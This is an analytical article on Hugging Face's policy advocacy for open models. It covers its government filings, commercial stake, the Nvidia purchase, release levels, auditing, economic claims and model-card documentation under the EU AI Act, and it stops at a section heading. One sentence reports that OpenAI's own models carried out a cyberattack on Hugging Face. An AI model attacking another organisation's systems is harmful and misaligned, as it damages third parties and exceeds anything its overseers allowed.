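# Hugging Face's AI policy advocacy for open science and open models

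## Hugging Face, its policy team and what it stands to gain

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, the most widely used website for publishing and downloading AI models. Since 2022 its staff have argued, in answers to government consultations in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, that AI becomes safer and useful to more people when developers publish their models, share their research and document what they have built. Critics reply that a developer who publishes a powerful model also gives it to criminals and hostile states, and cannot take it back. Hugging Face has money at stake in this dispute because its business depends on published models. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for almost $13 billion.

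### The Hub and the meanings of "open"

Three French entrepreneurs founded the company in New York in 2016, according to the German broadcaster DW. On the Hub, developers upload each model or dataset to its own page and can add a model card, which describes the model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits. Other people download the files, adapt them and often upload the adapted version. A feature called Spaces lets visitors try a model in their browser.

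In September 2026 Nvidia counted more than 18 million users on the Hub, along with 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. About half of those models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular, or 0.01% of the models, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the year before the report, the largest share of any country.

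Developers mainly upload a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model, and much of the policy dispute is about who should have them.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface (API). Only the provider holds the model's weights. It can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or change the model at any time. The main products of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way.

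Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen family, both Chinese, are well-known examples. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. A fraudster can also run it unmonitored and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

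A fully open model comes with its training data, code and evaluations as well as its weights. The OLMo models from the research institute AI2 are the usual example. Outsiders can examine the training data and, if they can afford the computing power, retrain the model from scratch.

These labels apply to models, not companies. OpenAI, for example, sells hosted models and has also released the weights of GPT-OSS. Hugging Face often blurs the labels by using "open source" for the whole field, including DeepSeek-R1. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, objects to this usage in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. It holds that weights alone do not give people what they need to study and modify a system, because the original developer's choices about data and design carry over to everyone downstream. The distinction matters for judging Hugging Face's case because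 arguments about lower prices or independence from a supplier apply to any open-weight model, while arguments about scientific scrutiny of training data apply only where the developer has published the data.

### The team and its filings

Hugging Face describes its policy work as "rooted in the expertise of our many researchers and developers" and contrasts this with the usual practice of having a communications or global affairs department speak for the company. Most of the people involved have research backgrounds.

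Irene Solaiman, the most senior of them, studied public policy at Harvard and worked as a researcher at OpenAI, where she tested language models for social bias. She became Hugging Face's Head of Global Policy in 2022 and its Chief Policy Officer in 2025, according to the March 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *Irene Solaiman*. Yacine Jernite is Head of Machine Learning and Society. Jernite has a doctorate on language modelling and medical applications and had a coordinating role in BigScience, a research workshop on large language models, according to the contributor page *Yacine Jernite* at Tech Policy Press. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a computer scientist, was leading the company's EU policy work in October 2025, according to *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee* at Tech Policy Press. Avijit Ghosh is the first author of the March 2026 report on the state of open source, which he wrote with Kaffee, Jernite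 and Solaiman. Margaret Mitchell was Chief Ethics Scientist when she submitted a statement to a US Senate forum in November 2023.

The claim about researchers accurately describes who does the policy work, but it is less convincing as a claim that the work is independent of the company's interests. Hugging Face employs these researchers, and it has a chief policy officer, which means it has a policy function in the ordinary sense.

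The team calls its position "responsible openness". An earlier version of Hugging Face's policy page linked those words to a March 2023 newsletter, "Ethical Openness at Hugging Face", and linked the neighbouring phrases to its pages on model cards and on what content the platform allows. The team is therefore asking developers to publish with documentation, on a platform that has rules, which is a narrower position than "publish everything".

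Some of the output appears as blog posts under the heading "AI Policy @🤗", the emoji being the company's namesake. Hugging Face used the heading in August 2022 for comments on the interim report on a US National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics shared computing power and data, and again in June 2023 for a response on AI accountability. The fuller record is a public list of submissions, which had 36 entries on 24 May 2026:

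| Year | US | EU | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2026 (to March) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** | **10** | **4** | **36** |

A few entries are filings only in a loose sense. The EU column includes a response to the French data protection authority and a guide to the AI Act for open-source developers. Four of the US entries went to Congress and the other 18 to the executive branch. The list may also be incomplete, since the company adds entries after the fact. The response to the French authority dates from October 2023 but was missing from the November 2024 version. Private meetings with officials would not appear on the list because it covers only documents.

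Nearly every entry answers a question from some authority, so the subjects reflect governments' priorities as much as the team's. The first, from June 2022, concerns the research resource. In 2023 and 2024, US agencies asked about accountability, misuse and widely available weights. The three filings of 2026 deal with federal science policy, the security of AI agents, and talent for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science. The number of filings shows where officials were consulting, but it is a poor guide to what the team would have raised unprompted and does not measure influence.

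Clément Delangue, the chief executive, also speaks on AI policy. The list includes his testimony to a House committee in June 2023 and his statement for a Senate forum that September, but he mostly makes his case in interviews and open letters. In 2026 he signed a letter with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and more than twenty other companies that urged the US government to support open models and not restrict them, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. In September, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, Delangue argued that existing cyber laws are probably enough to govern AI, a remark Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack...* for the conservative site Townhall. His offhand remark does not commit the policy team, whose position on a given rule is in what it sent to the agency that proposed the rule.

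### The commercial interest

Hugging Face is small for a company with its reach. Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future*, discussed its passing $100 million in annual recurring revenue in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put annualised revenue at $150 million in September. Part of the income comes from organisations' subscriptions. More than 200,000 companies use the platform, so $150 million would average less than $750 per company a year, which suggests that many pay little or nothing.

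Users come to the Hub for its models. If a government made developers get a licence before publishing weights, fewer models would reach the Hub and Hugging Face would have less to build a business on. The company could also be regulated as a platform. On 30 July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face about sexual deepfakes. It cited a finding by the watchdog AI Forensics, first reported in WIRED, that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily altered a photograph of a clothed woman to undress her. Hugging Face therefore has a stake in what its policy team says about who should answer for the misuse of a model, since the company itself could be held responsible.

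The sale to Nvidia gives Hugging Face more to gain or lose from AI policy. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would pay $12.93 billion for the company, about 86 times its annualised revenue and nearly three times the $4.5 billion at which investors had valued it in 2023. Fortune (2026) took the price as a sign that Nvidia values Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI more than its present business. That position would be worth much less if governments restricted open weights. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an equity programme to retain employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). If that programme covers staff in general, the employees who write the company's policy filings also gain from the sale.

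Nvidia sells chips, so its interest differs from Hugging Face's. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, argues that thousands of specialised models running everywhere create more demand for chips than a few closed services would. The specialised models also protect Nvidia against big customers that design their own chips. But Nvidia also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not purely gain when open models beat closed ones.

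Nvidia had already invested in Hugging Face in its 2023 funding round. In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia, because the investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to stay independent. "This summer, the planets aligned," Delangue said of the change of mind, Fortune (2026) reported.

Huang's announcement included a pledge that "Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem." Developers will still choose their own models, software frameworks, cloud providers and chips, and nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the Hub or deploy from it. Stanciuc notes that the promise matters commercially because the platform runs on hardware that competes with Nvidia's, and its neutrality is a large part of why developers use it.

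A promise not to require Nvidia's products does not rule out nudging people towards them, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) names such steering as the thing to watch. Some analysts and developers fear that support for rival chips will slowly decay through neglect until Nvidia's are the only practical choice. Delangue told critics, in a reply quoted by SiliconANGLE, that "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it", meaning that anyone may copy the code and carry on without the company. That is true of the software but much less true of the Hub, since a copy of the code does not include the Hub's 18 million users or the servers that hold its 3 million models.

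It is also unclear how firmly Nvidia has bound itself to its four promises. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), from the small tracking site Inside the Suits, compared them with Nvidia's filing to the US securities regulator and found three there. The fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware, rests on Huang's word. Huang left the post of chief executive on 12 November and resumed it on 1 December. The announcement also does not mention the policy team or whether it will still speak for itself in Washington and Brussels once Nvidia owns the company.

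Regulators have not yet cleared the deal. On 28 October, Reuters learned from two people familiar with the matter that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The questions run alongside a longer investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, the department has also examined Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, an open-source software company, where Nvidia likewise promised to keep access open. These questions are not a finding of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that the companies still expected to close in the first half of 2027.

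An interest of this size is a good reason to check what Hugging Face tells governments, but it does not make any of it false. Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers depends on facts about attacks and defences, which are the same whoever reports them. Interest mainly affects what a party chooses to present, because it picks the studies that suit it and passes quickly over the drawbacks. Checking Hugging Face's claims therefore means looking up the evidence it cites and looking for evidence it left out. Opponents of open weights who sell hosted models need the same scrutiny, because a restriction on open weights would rid them of cheap competitors.

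Hugging Face has made some statements that go against its own interest, and these deserve extra credit. The finding that 200 models draw about half of all downloads comes from its own data and fits poorly with the idea that openness spreads power widely. The Open Source Initiative has since used it to warn about concentration. The filing dates also help readers check whether the company's interests affect its arguments. The two filings from 2022 predate Nvidia's 2023 investment, and everything on the list up to March 2026 predates the agreement to sell. Readers can compare these with later filings to see whether the team's arguments shift after the deal closes.

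## The case for open models, as put to the US government

Hugging Face's policy team treats openness as a matter of degree rather than asking officials to choose between open and closed AI. It asks who gets access to which parts of a system. The approach goes back to a paper Irene Solaiman published in February 2023, a year before the team's main filing on open weights.

### Degrees of openness

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of release:

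| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More of the system at each step, while the developer studies misuse | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney |
| API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT |
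| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Further down the table, outsiders can study more of the system, but the developer has less control over what they do with it. Developers can gate the hosted, API and downloadable levels, admitting only people who accept conditions or get approval. Solaiman considered gating a real but imperfect barrier, because approved users can share the files. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

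The levels do not form a perfect scale, since "staged" describes timing and the others describe access, but they remain in use. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) cited Solaiman's spectrum and placed Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data. Few developers go further. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the full data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

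In March 2024 Hugging Face presented this thinking to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. NTIA had asked whether the wide availability of model weights called for government action. Hugging Face recommended looking separately at a model's datasets, the trained model, and the way its developer trains and deploys it, because problems can arise at any of these points. A biased dataset can produce a biased model whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and a badly designed app can cause harm even if its model works well elsewhere.

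The team also split "widely available" into breadth (how varied the people with access are) and scale (how many there are). A developer that gives 50 independent research groups gated access to its weights has breadth but little scale. A popular chatbot has enormous scale, but its users can't inspect the model. The team argued that breadth does the most for safety because it brings in people who have no stake in the developer's success.

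*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), published two years after the gradient paper, distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can use in practice. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skills) and utility (such as the languages a model handles and the quality of its documentation). The co-authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, so the framework is not solely the company's work.

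They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 takes eight newer chips costing $256,000 in total. Anyone with an account could query the closed GPT-4 for a few cents. By this measure, a closed model can be more accessible than an open-weight one, at least for people who only want answers. The hardware costs also keep some criminals from running the large open-weight models, but not smaller ones that run on a laptop.

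### What an outside auditor can measure

Hugging Face told NTIA that ordinary API access does not reliably let an auditor determine how much electricity a language model uses, whether it has memorised passages from its training data, or whether its developer trained it on the questions later used to test it. Training on test questions, known as contamination, makes a model look more capable than it is.

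With a hosted model, the auditor cannot attach a power meter to the provider's servers, and has to accept the provider's figure for energy use or estimate it from response times. To look for memorised text, the auditor can enter the start of a known passage and see whether the model continues it word for word. But the provider may filter such output, so finding none is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text. To check for contamination, the auditor can compare scores on tests published before and after the model's training ended. A sharp drop on the newer tests suggests contamination, though those tests may be harder.

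Open weights let the auditor run the model on a metered machine and measure exactly how much energy it uses there, although a large data centre may use less energy per answer. The auditor can also see, without a filter, the probability that the model assigns to each next word of a passage, which reveals memorisation even when the model would not normally produce the text. The same probabilities give a better contamination test. The auditor compares the probability that the model assigns to the test questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the test should not consistently assign a higher probability to the published order.

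An auditor can search the training data of a fully open model. Finding test questions there confirms that the model was trained on them. The auditor can also count the copies of a memorised passage to see whether repetition explains the memorisation. Training records may also show how much energy the training used, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Researchers can measure the electricity a model uses in operation if they have its weights, but they may only be able to infer contamination until someone publishes the training data. For most models that people call open, developers publish only the weights.

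### Does evaluation require publication?

The team gave NTIA other reasons evaluators need a model's weights. Developing a new test takes many trial runs, which are cheaper on a model the researcher controls. Hugging Face's researchers, for example, used open models to develop tests for bias in image generators before applying them to commercial ones. Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, so a second researcher may not be able to reproduce the first one's result.

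Researchers' habits fit this account. In the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one, though some researchers may have chosen open models simply because they were free. The figure comes from Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report on the state of open source, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

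The main objection is that auditors need access to the weights but the public does not. A provider could let chosen auditors work on its own servers, with meters and raw probabilities, without publishing anything. The team concedes as much when it distinguishes between breadth and scale, since it offers gating as a way to get one without the other. But it wanted access to go above all to outside organisations with no direct relationship to the developer, and it warned that developers' own tests may understate a model's limits. That is a good argument for having someone independent choose the auditors. It also supports keeping some capable models public so that researchers can develop methods on them, though it does not show that every model should be downloadable.

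### Open research and the field's advances

In the same response, the team wrote that most of the innovation behind recent AI products came from open and academic research. Its examples include PyTorch, the free software that most developers use to build models, and the published work behind OpenAI's video generator Sora. A year later, Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) added to these examples attention mechanisms and the transformer, the design used in almost all current language models.

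These examples are sound, but they mainly show the value of published papers and free software. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other laboratories could build on the paper without any weights from Google. Meta created PyTorch, which is free software. A government could accept these examples and still conclude that companies should publish methods and keep their most powerful weights private. The team's better evidence is work that required a trained model, such as making large models small enough for ordinary computers or merging several models into one. The team gave no count of advances to support the word "most".

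### The thousandfold return

On the economic benefits of openness, the team told NTIA that money invested in open technology yields more than 1,000 times as much value elsewhere in the economy. The figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion, which is its supply-side value. Its demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, is what companies would spend if each had to write its own version of every such program it uses.

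Dividing the second number by the first does give about 2,100, but this ratio is not a return on investment. If open-source software vanished, many companies would buy a shared commercial product for far less than it would cost each of them to write their own copy, so $8.8 trillion overstates what they gain. The estimate also leaves out the effort that went into the many programs that failed. And we can't infer what the next dollar would earn from an average over existing software.

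In March 2025 Hugging Face (2025) repeated the claim in a stronger form, telling the White House of a "2000x multiplier effect" and writing that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion. This turned an estimate of replacement costs into a forecast. The same paragraph credits open source with €65 billion to €95 billion of European GDP in 2018. The European Commission study behind that figure compared it with about €1 billion of company investment, so the GDP figure was 65 to 95 times as large. That would still be an excellent return, but it is less than a twentieth of the 2000x multiplier.

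All of these figures also concern software, so they may not apply to models. Companies use the same code library for years, whereas Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. Large models are also expensive to run.

Prices give more direct evidence about models. In one software engineering test in the Fall 2026 report, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A buyer who chose GLM-5.3 would save more than two-thirds of the price and get nearly the same results on this test. But closed companies sell cheaper models too. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), a software vendor's analysis, identifies the strongest model at each budget. Open-weight models were the best choice at 41% of budgets in June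 and only 3% by the end of October. The saving from choosing an open model over an expensive closed one can therefore disappear when the buyer also considers cheaper closed models.

### Keeping data at home

The team argued that a company that runs a model itself can keep its records away from outside providers, stay on the same version for as long as it likes, and train the model on private data without sharing them. The team also warned NTIA that good data would become the next source of monopoly as training costs fell, because providers of hosted models collect so much of it.

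This benefit depends on users running the model themselves, and many do not. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Its customers send their data to an outside company just as OpenAI's do, though they can later switch to another host or run the model themselves.

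Running a model on one's own hardware also means giving up some capability. Mozilla put the best model that fits on a single server 10 points below the top of a general capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. In its survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. About 27% of respondents complained of infrastructure costs and 26% of security, privacy or compliance problems. A hospital that can't let patient records leave the building may still find a weaker model well worth having, but a company without such constraints may need only a provider's contractual promise to delete its data.

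### Who gains power from open releases

Hugging Face presents open weights as a remedy for concentrated power because they let more companies build products and leave fewer dependent on one supplier. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disagree in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They argue that a few large companies control the computing power, data and development tools that AI requires, and that publishing a model leaves this control in place. They say publishing can even strengthen it, because outsiders improve the company's product for free and get used to its tools.

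Hugging Face's own figures partly support the critics. Just 200 models account for half of all downloads, and its Summer 2026 report found that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2%, as the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. These numbers need careful interpretation because many repositories are experiments that nobody else was meant to use, and automated systems inflate the counts for small models. Models with under a billion parameters, far smaller than any leading chatbot, make up 83% of downloads where the size is known.

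According to the spring report, industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. But these developers mostly compress, adapt and redistribute models that larger organisations trained. Open weights have therefore spread the power to modify models much more than the power to create them, and Widder and colleagues are right about the latter.

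Control has also moved between countries. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. According to the Summer 2026 report, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July were adapted or converted from Chinese models. A market that depends less on OpenAI but more on Alibaba is a mixed result for US officials.

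American observers draw different lessons from this. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which cheap open models win users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. On that account, open release is a source of Chinese industrial strength. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, blames American laboratories for working in silos (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). The openness he favors suits his company, but a ban on publishing American weights would leave the Chinese ones online and remove their main competitors.

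### The Action Plan response and the claim of parity

The March 2025 filing, by Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Solaiman, answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. A year earlier the team had discussed bias, equity and sexual deepfakes, partly because NTIA asked about risks and rights. The 2025 filing was already mainly about national competition. It discussed American leadership and made three recommendations.

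Hugging Face first asked the government to treat open source and open science as the foundation of success in AI by expanding the National AI Research Resource, reserving some public computing power for open projects and giving tax incentives to organisations that contribute to public datasets. It then asked the government to favour efficient and reliable models, with federal standards for measuring energy use similar to the Energy Star label on appliances. Finally, it recommended securing AI through openness. Agencies would require good documentation, apply existing cybersecurity practice to AI and, in the most sensitive settings, run open-weight models on machines with no internet connection.

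Hugging Face lists two later filings. In May 2025 it commented on the national plan for AI research and development, which sets priorities for public research money. In February 2026 it commented on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as running code with little supervision. It had already given its general position on both subjects in the Action Plan filing, which called for funding shared infrastructure and open data, and for treating AI systems "first and foremost" as digital information systems, to which decades of security experience apply.

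The team argued to the White House that open models deserved this support because they had "caught up to and in certain cases, surpassed" closed ones. Its first example was OlympicCoder, a small Hugging Face model that beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at competitive programming, a narrow skill for which Hugging Face had specially trained it. The filing describes the contest as mathematics in one place and coding in another. OlympicCoder was also adapted from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes it an awkward example of American leadership. The second example was OLMo 2, which the team said matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Its developer, AI2, had claimed only that it beat GPT-4o mini, an older model that is weaker at reasoning.

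A broader comparison does not support the claim. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days each major open-weight model came out after the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1, released two months before the filing, was 130 days behind. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

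Hugging Face now makes a more careful claim about how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024, when NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones, the team answered that "timelines vary" and gave no number. Its Fall 2026 report puts the lag at two to five months, in line with Raschka's figures. The report also shows how much the gap depends on the task. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most other open models stayed below 10%. Most of the team's economic argument still holds with a lag of a few months, but such a lag doesn't support telling a government that open models have caught up with closed ones.

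### What Washington decided

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights for the models then available, because there was too little evidence to justify limits. It did not rule out future limits, and it wanted the government to collect evidence on risks, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act. These recommendations suited Hugging Face, which had urged officials to target harmful uses rather than the way a developer releases a model. But many of the hundreds of organisations and individuals who commented had asked for much the same.

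The Action Plan of July 2025 went further and made it federal policy to encourage open-source and open-weight models, while leaving each developer to decide whether to publish. It backed the National AI Research Resource, better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and efforts to help small businesses adopt open models. Hugging Face had argued for the first two, but the consultation drew more than 10,000 comments on all subjects, and the overlap does not show that the company's filing caused the plan to include them. The plan omitted the company's proposed energy rating. It also ordered an evaluation that the company had not requested, checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

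The question came up again in the summer of 2026, when Washington "debated a ban and declined it," in the words of Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian.

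## Documentation, model cards and the EU AI Act

The debate in Washington was about whether developers may publish model weights at all. EU law allows them to, and the debate there has been about what they must document. Hugging Face's policy team has long promoted documentation as a way to make open models accountable, but it also asked EU legislators for lighter duties on open developers.

### Model cards, datasheets and governance cards

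*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers then at Google, proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages meant to inform people of a model's faults before it is put into use. Companies had deployed face-recognition systems before anyone exposed their disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

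The most important part of the proposal is the quantitative analyses. The developer reports test results separately for each group, and for combinations such as age and sex, because a model with a good average score can still perform poorly for older women. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues asked for less about training data, accepting that a developer might be unable to describe it in full. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where a model card is a text file with a machine-readable header.

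*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to data. Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, and the paper proposes that dataset creators likewise explain why a dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for.

A governance card covers the decisions behind a whole project. BigCode, which Hugging Face led with the software company ServiceNow, trained StarCoder, a model that writes code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) records who decided what, who paid, and how the project treated the programmers whose code it used. It reports, for example, that Hugging Face paid $39,000 for data annotation and that training the base model took about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Programmers could check whether the training dataset, The Stack, contained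 their code and ask BigCode to remove it. Anyone who downloaded the dataset had to agree to keep their copy up to date so that it would reflect later removals.

Hugging Face explained why it relies on documentation such as model cards in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 paper with Creative Commons, Open Future, the code host GitHub and the non-profit AI groups EleutherAI and LAION. Programmers can usually explain and reproduce what ordinary software does if they have its source code. But a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which nobody can determine by inspecting the finished model.

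The coalition's example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, and because LAION had published that model's training dataset, a reporter could search it and find images that encouraged the sexualised output. That is a good argument for publishing data, but not for model card summaries, which would not have let the reporter find those images.

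### What developers write in practice

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories on the Hub as they stood on 1 October 2022. Two of the authors worked at Hugging Face. They found cards in 32,111 repositories, or 43%, and those models drew 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords that mark the usual sections:

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
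|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had built a model but not how well it worked or where it failed. Few model cards had an environmental section, and automatic training tools had written about 85% of those sections.

The researchers also tested whether model cards affect use. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Among the 16 models that received cards in the second week of the trial, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). Among the 26 that received them in the first week, downloads rose by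 2.2%, about the same as in the control group.

The Thanksgiving holiday fell in the three weeks after both uploads and affected the control models too, which weakens Liang and colleagues' suggestion that it may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The trial is weak evidence that model cards raise downloads, and it did not measure whether people used the models more safely.

Cards have become more common since then. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a card file for 66.4% of about 3 million models in September 2026, but did not check whether the files had any useful content. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had cards and 75% had safety-specific content, but only 21%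 had an acceptable-use policy. The safety passages often consisted of a general warning, with no account of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool could fill 19.5% of the model-card fields. It found a licence for 73% of the models but a named dataset for only 39%. The tool may miss information that developers wrote as ordinary prose. A few fields came back empty for almost every model, which suggests that the gaps reflect a mismatch between the tool and the Hub as well as poor documentation.

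Studies of smaller samples found better documentation in some areas. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 model cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how the model reaches its outputs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

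Studies disagree about whether popular models have better documentation. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) and Liang and colleagues found that they do. Chae and colleagues found no relationship, probably because they compared only the top 500 models with each other. Within that group, the developer's habits mattered more than popularity. Meta and Google mentioned safety much more often than Alibaba's Qwen team did.

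Dataset documentation is worse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.5% described the source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. Voluntary documentation has therefore been weakest on data, the subject that the team's argument for documentation depends on.

### The five requests of 2023

When the coalition published its paper, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had each produced a draft of the AI Act and were about to negotiate the final text. The team presented its five requests in a post, Hugging Face's *Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*. They fared unevenly:

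| Request | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" clearly | The articles contain no definition, but a non-binding recital describes open-source components as including software, data and models |
| Keep collaborative development and public repositories outside the Act | Open-source AI systems are largely exempt, but open GPAI models get only partial relief |
| Have an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Commission has an AI Office, and an Advisory Forum brings in outside groups |
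| Let researchers run limited real-world tests under the research exception | Purely scientific models are exempt, but Article 2(8) keeps real-world testing outside the exception for work before a product's release |
| Set proportionate duties for "foundation models" | All GPAI models carry basic duties, and systemic-risk models carry more |

The coalition had the least success on real-world testing. It had objected to a sentence in Parliament's draft that excluded such testing from the exception, but the final Act contains nearly the same sentence. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out that the exception for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses, so open licensing does not fully protect researchers either.

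The coalition got most of what it wanted on foundation models. It had accepted that every foundation model on the market should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment, but it objected to duties that volunteers could hardly perform, such as running a quality management system or keeping records for ten years. The final Act also exempts open GPAI models from the technical documentation requirement, even though the coalition had not objected to it. The coalition's second request would have gone further than the Act for some developers, though, because groups that only shared a model in a public repository would have had no duties.

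### How the open-source exemption works

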